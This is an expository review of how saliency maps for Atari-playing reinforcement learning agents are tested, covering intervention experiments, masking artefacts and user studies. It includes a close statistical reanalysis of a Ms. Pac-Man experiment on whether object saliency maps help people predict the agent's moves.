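Sundar's other argument for focusing on objects uses adversarial noise rather than erasing anything. This noise is a change to an image that people can hardly notice but that alters the network's output. In one Freeway frame, it switched the agent's action from up to down. As Sundar tightened the limit on the noise, the remaining noise fell only on objects. This supports explaining decisions in terms of objects, but the evidence is a few example frames from two games, and it does not test how a map ranks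 objects.

Huber and colleagues reversed the deletion test. They hid the whole frame, then uncovered 84 pixels at a time (about 1.2% of the frame), starting with those the map ranked as most important. The faster the network's output recovers, the better the map. They tested five methods on DQN agents for four games, with 1,000 frames per game. Object saliency was not among them, but occlusion was, which similarly paints over one small square after another. The table gives the scores for occlusion maps in Ms. Pac-Man when the test measured the Q-value, with higher scores being better.

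| Map | Test hides pixels with black | Test hides pixels with random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Each kind of occlusion map did well in one test and worse than a random map in the other. Grey occlusion probably suits the noise test because grey is the average of the noise, so a high score may mean only that the map and the test hide pixels in a similar way. This may not explain Sundar's result, because that test seems to have filled the patches with random values, while the object saliency maps used inpainting or the background colour.

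### Testing what people read into the maps

People usually go beyond the claim that some pixels affect the output and explain what the agent is doing. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested explanations of this kind in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They began with 90 papers that cited work on saliency maps for game-playing agents. Eleven of the papers used the maps to make a total of 46 claims about agents. Forty of these claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. The untested claims include one by Greydanus and colleagues that their Pong agent had learned a fixed routine.

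Some of the claims are hard to test because it is unclear what observation would prove them wrong. According to one paper, an agent in a racing game "celebrates in advance" as it nears its target. According to another, an agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy.

Two of the three tested claims came from Annasamy and Sycara's object-level maps. The maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet beside a path it had followed in training. The agent did not eat the pellet and repeated its old moves. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them.

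Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim in the form "object X is salient, so the agent has learned to recognise Y, which results in behaviour Z". A researcher can then change the game and see whether the claim still holds. They distinguish three kinds of intervention.

| Intervention | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | The pixels, but not the game | Adding noise that a person cannot see |
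| Semantics-preserving | The pixels and the game, but not the concept under test | Mirroring the playing field |
| Fat-hand | The pixels, the game and the concept under test | Moving the player's character somewhere else |

Painting over a ghost is usually a distortion, because the ghost disappears from the picture but can still catch Ms. Pac-Man. A fat-hand intervention changes too much at once. If a researcher moves Ms. Pac-Man away from a ghost, the walls and dots around her also change, and any of these changes could explain her next move.

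Atrey and colleagues ran their own experiments in Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which researchers can set the position of every object. They trained agents on Breakout and Amidar with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, and made object saliency maps, blur maps and pixel saliency maps of the same altered states.

### Moved bricks, false scores and nearby enemies

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A tunnel through the bricks lets the ball bounce around behind them and destroy many in a row. In one frame, the tunnel was highly salient, which fits the popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If the claim is right, the saliency should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. But saliency on the tunnel weakened when the researchers moved the bricks left and grew when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not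 restore the pattern.

The saliency therefore depended on where the tunnel was, not just on whether there was one. This is evidence against the claim that the agent aims at any tunnel, but the agent may still have learned to aim at tunnels in the places where they usually appeared. The experiment measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball, so it does not establish what the agent was aiming at.

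In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player has to cover every passage while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues falsified the displayed score in four ways and ran the agent 50 times with each, for 1,000 steps per run. The agent's rewards changed in every case, usually because it died early, yet the saliency of the score stayed close to its normal pattern. The table shows how closely changes in reward were related to changes in object saliency.

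| Displayed score | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | below 0.001 |
| Replaced by a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | below 0.001 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | 0.20 |
| Starts at 3,000 and counts down | 0.119 | below 0.001 |

The paper's main text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but its appendix, where these figures come from, lists three significant ones. They are weak, since the largest accounts for less than 8% of the variation. They may also be partly an artefact, because the researchers set saliency to zero once an agent had died.

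This experiment partly supports the map. The map marked the score display as important, and falsifying the display did change how well the agent played. But the further assumption that the amount of saliency shows how the agent will behave did not hold. Huber and colleagues suggest that a score display can be salient without guiding moves because it indicates how well the game is going, which affects the Q-values of all actions. In their study, most methods often highlighted the score in Ms. Pac-Man, but none of the maps they looked at from SARFA, which measures effects on the choice of action, did so.

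The last experiment tested the impression that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach, as they would if the agent had learned to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, Atrey and colleagues found almost no relation between distance and object saliency for most of the five enemies. The clearest exception was one enemy that was more salient when closer (a correlation of −0.275). They then moved salient enemies nearer to the player or further away. The correlations ranged from −0.063 to 0.039, and none was significant. A rough calculation from the p-values suggests that they tested about 110 to 150 moved positions for most enemies, which is enough to rule out a strong relation but not a weak one.

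On the blur maps, all five enemies were more salient in ordinary play when they were closer, with correlations between distance and salience of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one of the five correlations remained significant, at −0.13. The pattern in ordinary play was real, but moving the enemies showed that distance itself was probably not its main cause.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are "an exploratory tool" that can suggest hypotheses about an agent but cannot establish them. Their experiments cover only two games and one type of agent, A2C. Because A2C has no Q-values, they tested an adapted version of the original object saliency formula. Still, a few plausible readings that fail are enough to show that plausibility is a poor guide to whether a reading is correct.

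An object saliency map records how the output changes when an enemy disappears from one frame. A nearby enemy behind a wall may have no effect, while a distant one may block the only route to the remaining passages. The lack of correlation with distance in the experiments therefore refutes one interpretation of the map but does not show that the map is wrong about what it measures. Huber and colleagues make the related objection that when a hypothesis fails, the method cannot show whether the map was faulty or people misread it.

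### Frames unlike anything in training

Masking can produce frames that never occur in play. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) warns that importance scores may then reflect how a model behaves on impossible inputs. Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes assigned a higher value to a fully masked frame than to the real one.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its training data. On an unfamiliar input, the output also depends heavily on accidents such as the network's random initial weights. Earlier critics had raised a different objection, that when a model does worse on an altered input, nobody can tell whether the cause is missing information or the input's unfamiliarity. Hase and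 colleagues reply that for one trained model the cause is clearly the researcher's change to the input.

One example is a model that classifies single words as positive or negative. To explain its output for a word, a researcher replaces the word with a placeholder and uses the difference between the two outputs as the importance score. The placeholder never appeared in training, so the model had no chance to learn anything about it. Similarly, two Ms. Pac-Man agents could play equally well but give very different values to a maze with a missing ghost.

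Researchers can check how much chance affects a map by training several agents from different random weights and comparing their maps. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, using blur maps of agents trained with PPO on six Atari games. The maps of five agents for the same frame had an average correlation of 0.92, so chance had little influence on them. The result may not hold for object saliency, because removing an object changes a frame more than blurring does. Neither Iyer and colleagues nor Sundar reports this check for object saliency.

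Hase and colleagues solve the problem for text by adding a second copy of each training example with most of its words removed. The models become much less sensitive to missing words and lose only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on average. A game-playing agent could likewise train on frames with some objects masked. But it would then be a different agent, and it would learn that an invisible ghost can still kill it. It would therefore treat a masked ghost as one in an unknown place, rather than as no ghost at all.

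*Optimal ablation for interpretability* describes another remedy: replacing the input with a value that is realistic given the other inputs. In Ms. Pac-Man, that could mean moving the ghost to another position where a ghost might be, instead of deleting it. The resulting screen could occur in play, but the test now measures the effect of the ghost's position rather than its presence.

### Scrambling the network's weights

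A map that reflects what an agent has learned should change when the network's weights are replaced with random ones. Huber and colleagues tested this by randomizing the output layer first, then one further layer at a time. At each stage, they made new maps of 1,000 frames per game and measured their similarity to the originals.

Most of the methods passed. The main exception was the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, even though this layer turns the network's internal features into Q-values. Huber and colleagues traced the problem to the method's formula, which combines the changes in the outputs for all actions. When they used only the chosen action's Q-value, the maps depended much more on the output layer. Replacing the blur with black made little difference.

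Object saliency also uses only the chosen action, so it should avoid this problem, but this study did not test it. A test would have to compare the objects' scores rather than the look of the maps, because a ghost's outline would stay in place even if its shading changed. The maps from LIME, a method that gives one score to each region of similar pixels, seemed almost unchanged by the scrambling on one of the three measures of similarity, probably because the borders between regions stayed in place.

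Passing this test is only a minimum requirement. It shows that the map depends on the trained weights, but the map could still rank the objects incorrectly.

### Following saliency during training

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) compared maps over the course of training. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the units of each earlier layer in turn, back to the pixels. They then added up the relevance within each object and calculated its share of the total. They call this share the agent's attention, though it describes influence on the output rather than a process of looking. Because they used the same 50 frames throughout, any change in the shares had to come from changes in the network's weights.

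Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the total attention for DQN and a related algorithm, QR-DQN, but only about 20% for A2C and PPO. The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all of the score they had reached in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played as well as before. Changing the score display and the wall above the bricks, which had received little attention, affected none of the agents.

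This is better evidence than a map alone, because the saliency went together with a measurable weakness and the harmless changes served as a control. But the four algorithms compared also differ in other ways, so something besides the attention to bricks could have caused the sensitivity to colour.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the reward but not the algorithm. They built a version of Pong with two balls and trained some agents to earn points from both and others from only one. In 100 trials, each agent could reach either ball but not both. Agents mostly went for the ball that had received more attention, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours. Agents that earned nothing from the second ball still gave it some attention and sometimes played it.

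Both findings held with three other saliency methods, but Beylier and colleagues did not test object saliency by masking. They also measured attention in Ms. Pac-Man, where it differed clearly between algorithms, but they did not test whether the differences affected play. Their list of objects for that game included the ghosts, fruit, lives and score but no dots, so the maps could not show how much the dots mattered.

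### Agreement with human gaze

Researchers sometimes compare a saliency map with where people look. Guo and colleagues trained a model to predict the gaze of expert Atari players and compared its predictions with blur maps of PPO agents. The average correlation rose from 0.170 before the agents were trained to 0.320 afterwards, and agents with higher scores tended to have more human-like maps.

Such agreement makes a map plausible, but not necessarily faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people. In the gaze study, even an untrained network, which had learned nothing about the game, produced maps that somewhat resembled human gaze, because it responded to visually striking parts of the screen.

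A faithful map can also disagree with human gaze because the agent plays differently from people. When Guo and colleagues trained a Breakout agent to give distant rewards almost full weight, its map highlighted the number of lives left, which people rarely look at. Changing the map to match human gaze would have hidden a real feature of the agent. Gaze is also an incomplete record of human thinking, since players can keep an object in mind without looking at it.

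In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps were more human-like just before the agent lost a life than in ordinary play. In one example, both the map and the predicted gaze highlighted the approaching ghost, but the agent still ran into it. Guo and colleagues suggest that the agent had detected the ghost but had learned a poor response. They warn that such interpretations are hypotheses, which researchers should test by changing the game.

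### A procedure for checking a claim

Suppose that an object saliency map suggests that a Ms. Pac-Man agent turned right because of a ghost on the left. A researcher could check this in four steps:

1. **State the claim.** Name the object and the behaviour, for example: "The agent turns right at this junction because a ghost is close on the left."
2. **Derive a prediction.** If the claim is true, the agent should turn right less often when the ghost is far away. Decide beforehand how large a difference would count.
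3. **Change the game state.** Move the ghost to a distant corridor and leave everything else alone. All four frames in the agent's input must show the new position. As a control, move a ghost with little saliency by a similar distance.
4. **Compare.** Count the right turns with and without the change, over many similar junctions and for both ghosts.

If the prediction fails, masking the ghost in the original frames can help explain why. If the agent changes its move when the ghost is masked but not when the ghost is elsewhere in the maze, the masked frame may have misled the researcher because it is unfamiliar to the agent. If the agent turns right in every case, the ghost may affect the Q-value without affecting the choice.

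Researchers no longer have to build every change themselves. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 ready-made variations of 16 Atari games, and the collection has since grown to more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Blüml and colleagues, who describe the larger collection, prefer changes that don't make a game harder for people, because otherwise a lower score might only mean that the new version is more difficult.

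Their Pong test, reported earlier, follows the same steps. The saliency maps suggested that the agents followed the ball. If so, they should still return it when the opponent stands still. The researchers found the byte of console memory that holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the ball was heading towards the agent, their program overwrote the opponent's vertical position with its previous value, so the opponent stopped moving. The agents' scores collapsed, which refuted the claim.

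## The Ms. Pac-Man experiment on predicting the agent

A map can pass all these checks and still not help the person looking at it. Iyer and colleagues showed 40 people object saliency maps of a Ms. Pac-Man agent to test whether the participants could match the maps to scenes from the game, use them to give sensible reasons for the agent's moves, and predict its next move.

### How the experiment worked

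The experiment took place at the University of Pittsburgh. According to Lewis and colleagues, the participants came from a graduate and an undergraduate class in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. They were 20 to 29 years old, with about as many women as men. The researchers projected the material for the whole room, and participants wrote their answers on paper. The session lasted 30 to 45 minutes.

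In the first task, matching, participants watched a five-second clip of the agent's play twice in each trial. The clip ended just after a crucial move, such as a turn at a junction. They then saw three object saliency maps, one from the moment of the decision, one from before it and one from after, and judged whether the maps belonged to the clip. After 2 practice trials, they completed 20 test trials. In ten of these, the maps came from the clip they had watched. In the other ten, the maps came from a different clip in which Ms. Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze but moved differently, so that participants could not succeed by checking her location alone. Anyone who answered "match" also had to explain why she had moved as she did.

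In the prediction task, the clip stopped just before the crucial move. Half the participants then saw three screenshots from the end of the clip, and the other half saw the object saliency maps of the same three frames. The answer sheet marked which directions the walls blocked. Participants chose one of the remaining directions, circled the objects they thought had influenced the agent, and explained their choice. The task had 2 practice trials and 10 test trials, all with new clips.

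Iyer and colleagues write that they divided the participants equally between the two conditions, but they do not say whether they did so at random. If the division partly followed the two classes, the groups may have differed in more than the material they saw. Iyer and colleagues also name O-DDQN as the player in the 2018 paper, whereas Sundar, who calls the experiment a pilot, writes that the clips came from a DQN.

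The researchers planned to check whether people's explanations agreed with the maps. They describe the explanations for one prediction trial but give no overall figures, so the experiment does not show whether maps help people give better reasons.

### Matching maps to clips

On average, participants judged 61.0% of the matching trials correctly, or about 12 of 20, with a standard deviation of 14.0 percentage points. Guessing would give 50%. With 40 participants, the 95% confidence interval extends about 4.5 points either side of the average, so luck is an unlikely explanation. (The confidence intervals in this account, and any p-values described as recalculated, are worked out from the published figures. Iyer and colleagues do not report them.)

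Accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first ten trials to 65.5% in the last ten. Iyer and colleagues call this a learning effect, and people may well have been getting used to the maps. But everyone saw the trials in the same order, so the later ones may have been easier.

Iyer and colleagues also report an area under the curve of 0.81, which they take to indicate good classification. This measure usually describes how well a score separates two kinds of item, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Here the score for each trial was the percentage of the 40 participants who answered "match". There are 100 ways to pair one of the ten matching trials with one of the ten non-matching trials, and 0.81 means that the matching trial received more "match" answers in about 81 of those pairs.

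The figure therefore describes the class's combined votes, not one person's ability. When someone answers only yes or no and half the trials match, the area under the curve equals the share of correct answers, so the average participant's value was 0.61.

Pooling votes makes a group appear much more accurate than its members because individual errors partly cancel out. Suppose every trial were equally hard and each person independently had a 61% chance of being right. A matching trial would then get about 24 "match" votes out of 40, and a non-matching one about 16. These counts would vary a little by chance, but the matching trial would get more "match" votes in about 98% of pairs. The actual figure was lower, probably because many people made the same mistake on some trials.

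Above-chance matching shows that the maps contain recognisable information about the scene, which Iyer and colleagues call a prerequisite for explaining behaviour. People may still not have understood the shading, because an object saliency map also shows where the objects are. A participant could compare the pattern of remaining dots with the clip and ignore how dark each dot was.

### Predicting the next move

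The group with maps predicted 58.0% of the agent's moves correctly and the group with screenshots 56.5%. The difference was not statistically significant. The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of answers. The table shows these numbers and the results for trial 9, which are discussed below.

| | Object saliency maps | Screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Average correct | 58.0% | 56.5% |
| Reported spread between people | ±12.8 | ±10.4 |
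| Correct answers, all ten trials | 116 of 200 | 113 of 200 |
| Correct answers, trial 9 | 12 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Correct answers, other nine trials | 104 of 180 (57.8%) | 108 of 180 (60.0%) |

The groups differed by three answers out of 200. The paper does not label its ± figures, so a reader must work out what they mean before estimating how large a benefit or harm the experiment could have missed. They are probably standard deviations, like the figure for the matching task. They cannot both be standard errors, because a standard error of 12.8 with 20 people would imply a standard deviation of 57 points, which is impossible for scores between 0% and 100% with an average of 58%.

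The standard error of the difference is then

√(12.8²/20 + 10.4²/20) = 3.7 points,

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +9 points. The data are therefore compatible with maps that cost people about half a correct answer in ten, and with maps that gain them almost a whole one. An experiment of this size would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if it were about 11 points or more.

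The experiment found no clear difference between maps and screenshots. Iyer and colleagues write that the two "proved equally helpful", but the experiment was too small to establish that. It does make a very large average benefit unlikely, at least for these ten situations and with this little training.

### The cherry and the pellets

The paper describes one prediction trial, the ninth, in detail. Ms. Pac-Man is moving down and reaches a junction, where she can turn left toward a cherry or keep going down toward some pellets.

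Of the people who saw screenshots, 75% predicted that Ms. Pac-Man would turn left, and all but one of their explanations mentioned the cherry. This is a sensible guess for anyone who knows the rules, since a cherry is worth far more than a pellet. Of the people who saw maps, 60% correctly predicted that she would keep going down. They circled the dark objects below her and mentioned them in their explanations.

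The trial shows how a map could help. The screenshot group had to rely on what a sensible player would want, but this agent did something else. The map showed which objects raised the value of the agent's move, and most people who saw it drew the right conclusion.

The overall result also depends heavily on a single scene, the one in trial 9. The map group gave seven more correct answers than the screenshot group in that trial but only three more in the whole task, so it was four behind in the other nine trials combined. If the researchers had chosen a different scene, the screenshot group might have come out slightly ahead.

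The map group had another advantage, because the published formula scores objects only for the action the agent chooses. If the researchers applied it to the last frame before the move, they computed the shading for the move that participants had to predict. In trial 9, the pellets were dark because they raised the value of going down. A participant could therefore succeed by following a rule such as "go towards the dark objects", without understanding the agent.

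This rule does not always work, but the maps contained a clue to the answer that the screenshots lacked, which makes the small overall difference more surprising. This clue also limits what we can conclude from a correct prediction, because a program that can draw such a map already has the agent's choice and could display it directly.

### Differences between trials

Two results from the analysis of variance were clearly significant. Some trials were much easier than others (F(9,342) = 11.18, p < 0.001), and the difference between the two groups changed from trial to trial (F(9,342) = 2.72, p = 0.005). The second result, called an interaction, means that maps seem to have helped in some situations and hurt in others, so the overall average hides effects in both directions.

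Iyer and colleagues then compared the groups on each trial separately. The screenshot group did better in trial 2 (p = 0.027), and the map group did better in trials 3 and 9 (p = 0.007 and p = 0.025). They do not describe the scenes in trials 2 and 3.

These p-values need a correction because they are the smallest of ten. If maps made no difference, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one of ten independent tests fell below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/10 = 0.005, and none of the three results meets that threshold. The result for trial 9 also depends on the choice of test. The published p-value of 0.025 is consistent with an ordinary t-test on 12 and 5 correct answers out of 20, while Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts, gives 0.054.

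Maps probably still affected some trials differently from others, even though the results for individual trials did not survive the correction. Three or more results below 0.05 in ten independent tests would occur by chance only about once in 90 experiments. The evidence is too weak to identify which trials differed. Trial 9 alone would be a risky basis for a theory of when maps help, especially since the researchers singled it out after seeing the results.

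The interaction also makes the overall comparison less certain than the interval of −6 to +9 suggests, because that interval accounts for the choice of people but not the choice of scenes. The gap between the groups had a standard deviation of about 23 points across trials, calculated from the published F values. If the ten scenes are treated as a sample of the game's crucial moves, the interval for the average benefit of maps widens to roughly −15 to +18 points. Testing more people on the same ten scenes would do little to narrow it.

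Large differences between trials are common in experiments of this kind. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, asked 86 people to predict an agent's moves in a version of noughts and crosses with 36 squares. The numbers who got each of the four predictions right were 10, 3, 3 and 80. When nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone succeeds, an explanation can make little visible difference to the scores. The study found no significant differences between its groups when it scored answers only as right or wrong.

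Koujalgi and colleagues also object that such scoring treats all mistakes alike. In trial 9, predicting "left" would be a small mistake if the agent valued turning left almost as highly as going down, and a serious one if it valued left far lower, but the experiment counted it as wrong either way. The agent's Q-values would show which it was, but Iyer and colleagues do not report them.

### Two p-values that do not fit

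Readers can check a p-value without the original data by recalculating it from the test statistic and its degrees of freedom. Two of the p-values for the matching task are inconsistent with these numbers.

| Result | Test statistic | Published p-value | Recalculated p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rose in the second half | t(39) = 3.10 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| More "match" answers when the maps did match | t(18) = 2.91 | below 0.001 | 0.009 |

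The first value is probably a misprint with a missing zero and makes the result look weaker than it was, while the second makes the result look stronger. Both results remain significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, so the conclusions don't change. Sundar's thesis and the 2020 chapter by Lewis and colleagues reprint the same values.

Such slips are common. In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) automatically checked over 250,000 p-values from eight leading psychology journals. Half the papers that used significance tests had at least one p-value that did not match its test statistic. In one in eight, the error was large enough that it may have changed the conclusion. The slip here does not change the conclusion.

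### A map instead of the screen

In the prediction task, the maps replaced the screenshots, so the task did not test what a map adds to the screen. As Iyer and colleagues point out, the screenshot group could see the walls and tell what each object was. The map group could see how much each object mattered to the agent, but not clearly what the objects were or where the walls ran. They still had some of this information, because everyone had just watched the clip and the answer sheets marked blocked directions. But having to remember whether a dark shape was a ghost or a cherry put them at a disadvantage that a real user, with the game still on the screen, would not have.

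Iyer and colleagues interpret the similar scores as a sign that the two kinds of picture contain complementary information and are both valuable. The map group may indeed have gained as much from the shading as it lost by not seeing the screen, in which case people with both pictures should do better than either group. But the scores would also be similar if neither picture helped and everyone relied on the clip. No group saw the clip alone, and none saw screenshots and maps together, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

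The order of the tasks may also have made the groups more alike. All 40 participants saw maps throughout the matching task before they made any predictions, so the screenshot group could have learned from the maps what this agent responds to and used that knowledge when predicting.

Iyer and colleagues suggest that the map group might have done better with more training and without the constraints of testing a whole class at once. Two practice trials are few for an unfamiliar kind of picture. The rise in matching accuracy would support this explanation if it came from learning and not from easier trials. But the map group had already seen the maps in 22 matching trials, including practice. Iyer and colleagues do not report whether people were told the correct answers as they went along. If not, practice may have taught them little about what the shading meant.

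The researchers also suggest using maps where they are most likely to help. Many of the agent's moves look like those of a human player, and people can predict them from the screen. Maps might be more useful when the agent does something strange, for example when it turns the wrong way and a ghost catches it. Trial 9 fits this idea. To use maps this way, though, a user would have to know in advance which moves will be strange, and that is much of what the map is supposed to show. The idea suits debugging better, because a developer can look up the map after seeing the agent make an odd move. The experiment did not test that use.

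### Whether people beat chance

In 2020, Lewis and colleagues, including three of the 2018 paper's researchers, interpreted the same numbers much more negatively. They wrote that people's ability to predict the next move from the maps "was not significantly greater than chance". They concluded that how the agent plays may seem quite alien to a human observer, and that predictions based on desires such as eating pellets or avoiding ghosts are no better than chance.

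Whether this is right depends on how many directions were open in each trial, because a guess is correct less often when there are more directions to choose from. Neither publication reports that number. Li and colleagues list nine joystick actions for the agent, but participants chose only among the directions that the walls left free.

| Open directions in every trial | Correct by guessing | Maps (58.0%) | Screenshots (56.5%) |
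|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 8.0 points above | 6.5 points above |
| 3 | 33.3% | 24.7 points above | 23.2 points above |
| 4 | 25% | 33.0 points above | 31.5 points above |

The claim is strongest if only two directions are open. Even then, the published averages and spreads put both groups significantly above 50% on these ten trials (recalculated p ≈ 0.01 for each). The claim is defensible only if it is about how people would do on new scenes. Accuracy varied so much between trials that, if the scenes are treated as a sample, the interval for both groups together runs from about 40% to 74%, which includes 50% but not 33.3% or 25%.

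Three open directions seem more likely than two for at least some trials. A crucial move usually happens at a junction, and Ms. Pac-Man can also turn back the way she came. In trial 9 she arrived from above and could go left or down, so she had three options if the answer sheet included reversing. Both example scenes that Sundar uses to illustrate the text generator also list three open directions. If most trials were like this, people predicted the agent far better than chance, and its play was less alien than it first seemed.

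Lewis and colleagues may have used "chance" loosely, to mean that the maps gave no advantage over the screenshots. The data fit that weaker claim, but it doesn't establish whether people can predict the agent. In their Ms. Pac-Man study, Towers and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by offering four possible answers to every question and stating that guessing would be right 25% of the time.

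## What other studies with people found

Iyer and colleagues found that people predicted the agent's next move about as well with object saliency maps as with screenshots. Other researchers have asked people which of two agents is sounder, what an agent is trying to achieve, how it makes decisions in general, and what a set of written rules would make it do. An explanation can help people answer one of these questions but not another.

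### Spotting a flawed agent

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help people find a deliberately planted flaw. They trained two Breakout agents to imitate an expert agent and added "hint pixels" to the top of every frame. For one agent, the pixels showed the expert's most likely move, while for the control agent they were random. The first agent could do well by using the hints instead of following the ball. The researchers could not tell the two agents apart by watching them play.

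In the test, 31 students watched videos of both agents and said which had the more robust strategy. They then watched the same videos overlaid with blur maps and answered again. The number who correctly chose the control agent rose from 11 (35.5%) to 18 (58.1%), while the number who chose the flawed agent fell from 15 to 8. The other five could not tell either time. At first, most students thought the flawed agent mainly used the ball. After seeing the maps, 67.7% named the hint pixels.

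Everyone saw the plain videos first, and no group watched them twice without maps. Some students may have changed their answers because of the second viewing, or because being asked again suggested that their first answer was wrong. Greydanus and colleagues report no significance test, and the published totals do not show how many students switched away from the right answer. A sign test gives p = 0.016 if none did and p = 0.065 if two did.

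The planted flaw was also unusually easy to recognise, because the hint pixels have no role in the game and any saliency there is suspicious. A flaw is harder to spot when the agent misuses something a good player would also watch, as the Pong agents did with the opponent's paddle. An object saliency map could have left out even the hint pixels if nobody had listed them as objects.

### Identifying the agent's goal

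Towers and colleagues trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and blue ghosts, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every step it survived, so its goal was to die quickly. The researchers recruited 100 people online, showed them explanations of the agents' decisions, and asked which of the four goals the agent had in each case. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation.

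| Explanation | Correct answers | Average rating of own understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |
| Guessing | 25% | |

People using the saliency map identified the agent's goal no better than chance. Their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. When the agent was trying to lose a life, people answered 37 times out of 100 that it was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and the network differ in which parts of the screen they treat as important for a given goal.

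Another likely reason is that SARFA scores don't show whether an object is good or bad for the agent. A highlighted ghost could be something the agent is fleeing, hunting or trying to run into. A map that showed whether each object raises or lowers the agent's estimated value might separate some of these cases, since a nearby ghost should lower that value for an agent rewarded for surviving and raise it for one rewarded for dying. The study did not include such a map.

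People were also poor judges of how well they were doing. They felt confident or very confident about 47% of their answers with the saliency map, but only about 24% of those answers were right. They rated their understanding almost the same with the video as with the sentence stating the next action, although the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers.

The video had an advantage because it showed the agent's behaviour over time, while the saliency map was a single still image. The study therefore does not show how well people would do with a video of saliency maps like the one Greydanus and colleagues used. The reward chart did well mainly for one goal, dying quickly. This was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could recognise it by the sign alone, and they got it right 50.5% of the time. Accuracy for the other three goals was close to guessing.

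### Splitting the Q-value by type of reward

Instead of showing which part of the screen influenced the agent, researchers can show which kind of reward it expects. This method, called reward decomposition, trains a separate Q-value for each type of reward c. The agent chooses its action by their sum:

Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

For example, a Q-value of 6 for going left might consist of 7 for dots, 1 for power pellets and −2 for the risk of dying. A chart shows each part as a bar. The method requires training the agent this way from the start, whereas saliency maps also work for existing agents.

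*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested these reward bars in Ms. Pac-Man and a driving game. The researchers trained agents with different priorities, such as eating dots or hunting blue ghosts, and asked people to work out what each agent preferred. Some participants saw the bars and others did not. Half the conditions showed situations that the agent often met, and half showed situations chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, a method that selects those in which the choice of action matters most.

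Reward bars helped people identify the agents' priorities, and they helped more than HIGHLIGHTS did. HIGHLIGHTS also helped in Ms. Pac-Man, and adding it to the bars was useful when two priorities were nearly equal. The bars helped even though people who had them saw still images, while people without them watched short videos.

The way Septon and colleagues decided the right answers may have favored the bars. They determined what the agents really preferred from the agents' actions and Q-values over several full games, and the bars display those same Q-values, split by reward. They used this method because an agent's priorities do not follow directly from the size of its rewards. For example, the Ms. Pac-Man agent with equal weights on all rewards concentrated on dots, although each dot was worth the least, because the maze holds so many.

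An earlier study, led by Huber in 2021, combined summaries of an agent's behaviour with saliency maps. According to Septon and colleagues, its results were promising overall, but people found the maps hard to interpret correctly. That was one reason for replacing the maps with reward bars.

### Describing an agent and predicting its moves

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, asked the same people both to predict an agent's moves and to describe how it worked. They built a simple strategy game in which a tank must attack an object in one of four areas around it. The agent gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies take damage. The participants were 124 people at Oregon State University with no training in AI. The researchers randomly assigned each session to one of four versions of the game: alone, with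 saliency maps, with reward bars, or with both.

These saliency maps treated each game object as a unit, but the program usually changed one property of an object rather than removing the object. It turned an enemy into a friend, made a large fort small, or changed an object's health by 30%, and recorded how much the Q-value changed. A viewer could therefore see whether a fort's health mattered more than its size. The maps showed the size of each effect but not its sign. The researchers told participants that the maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which is simpler than what the maps measure.

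For each of 14 moves, people made their prediction before they saw the explanation for that move, so the explanation could not give away the answer, as the maps in the 2018 Ms. Pac-Man experiment may have done. The explanations could help only if people applied what they had learned from earlier moves to a new situation.

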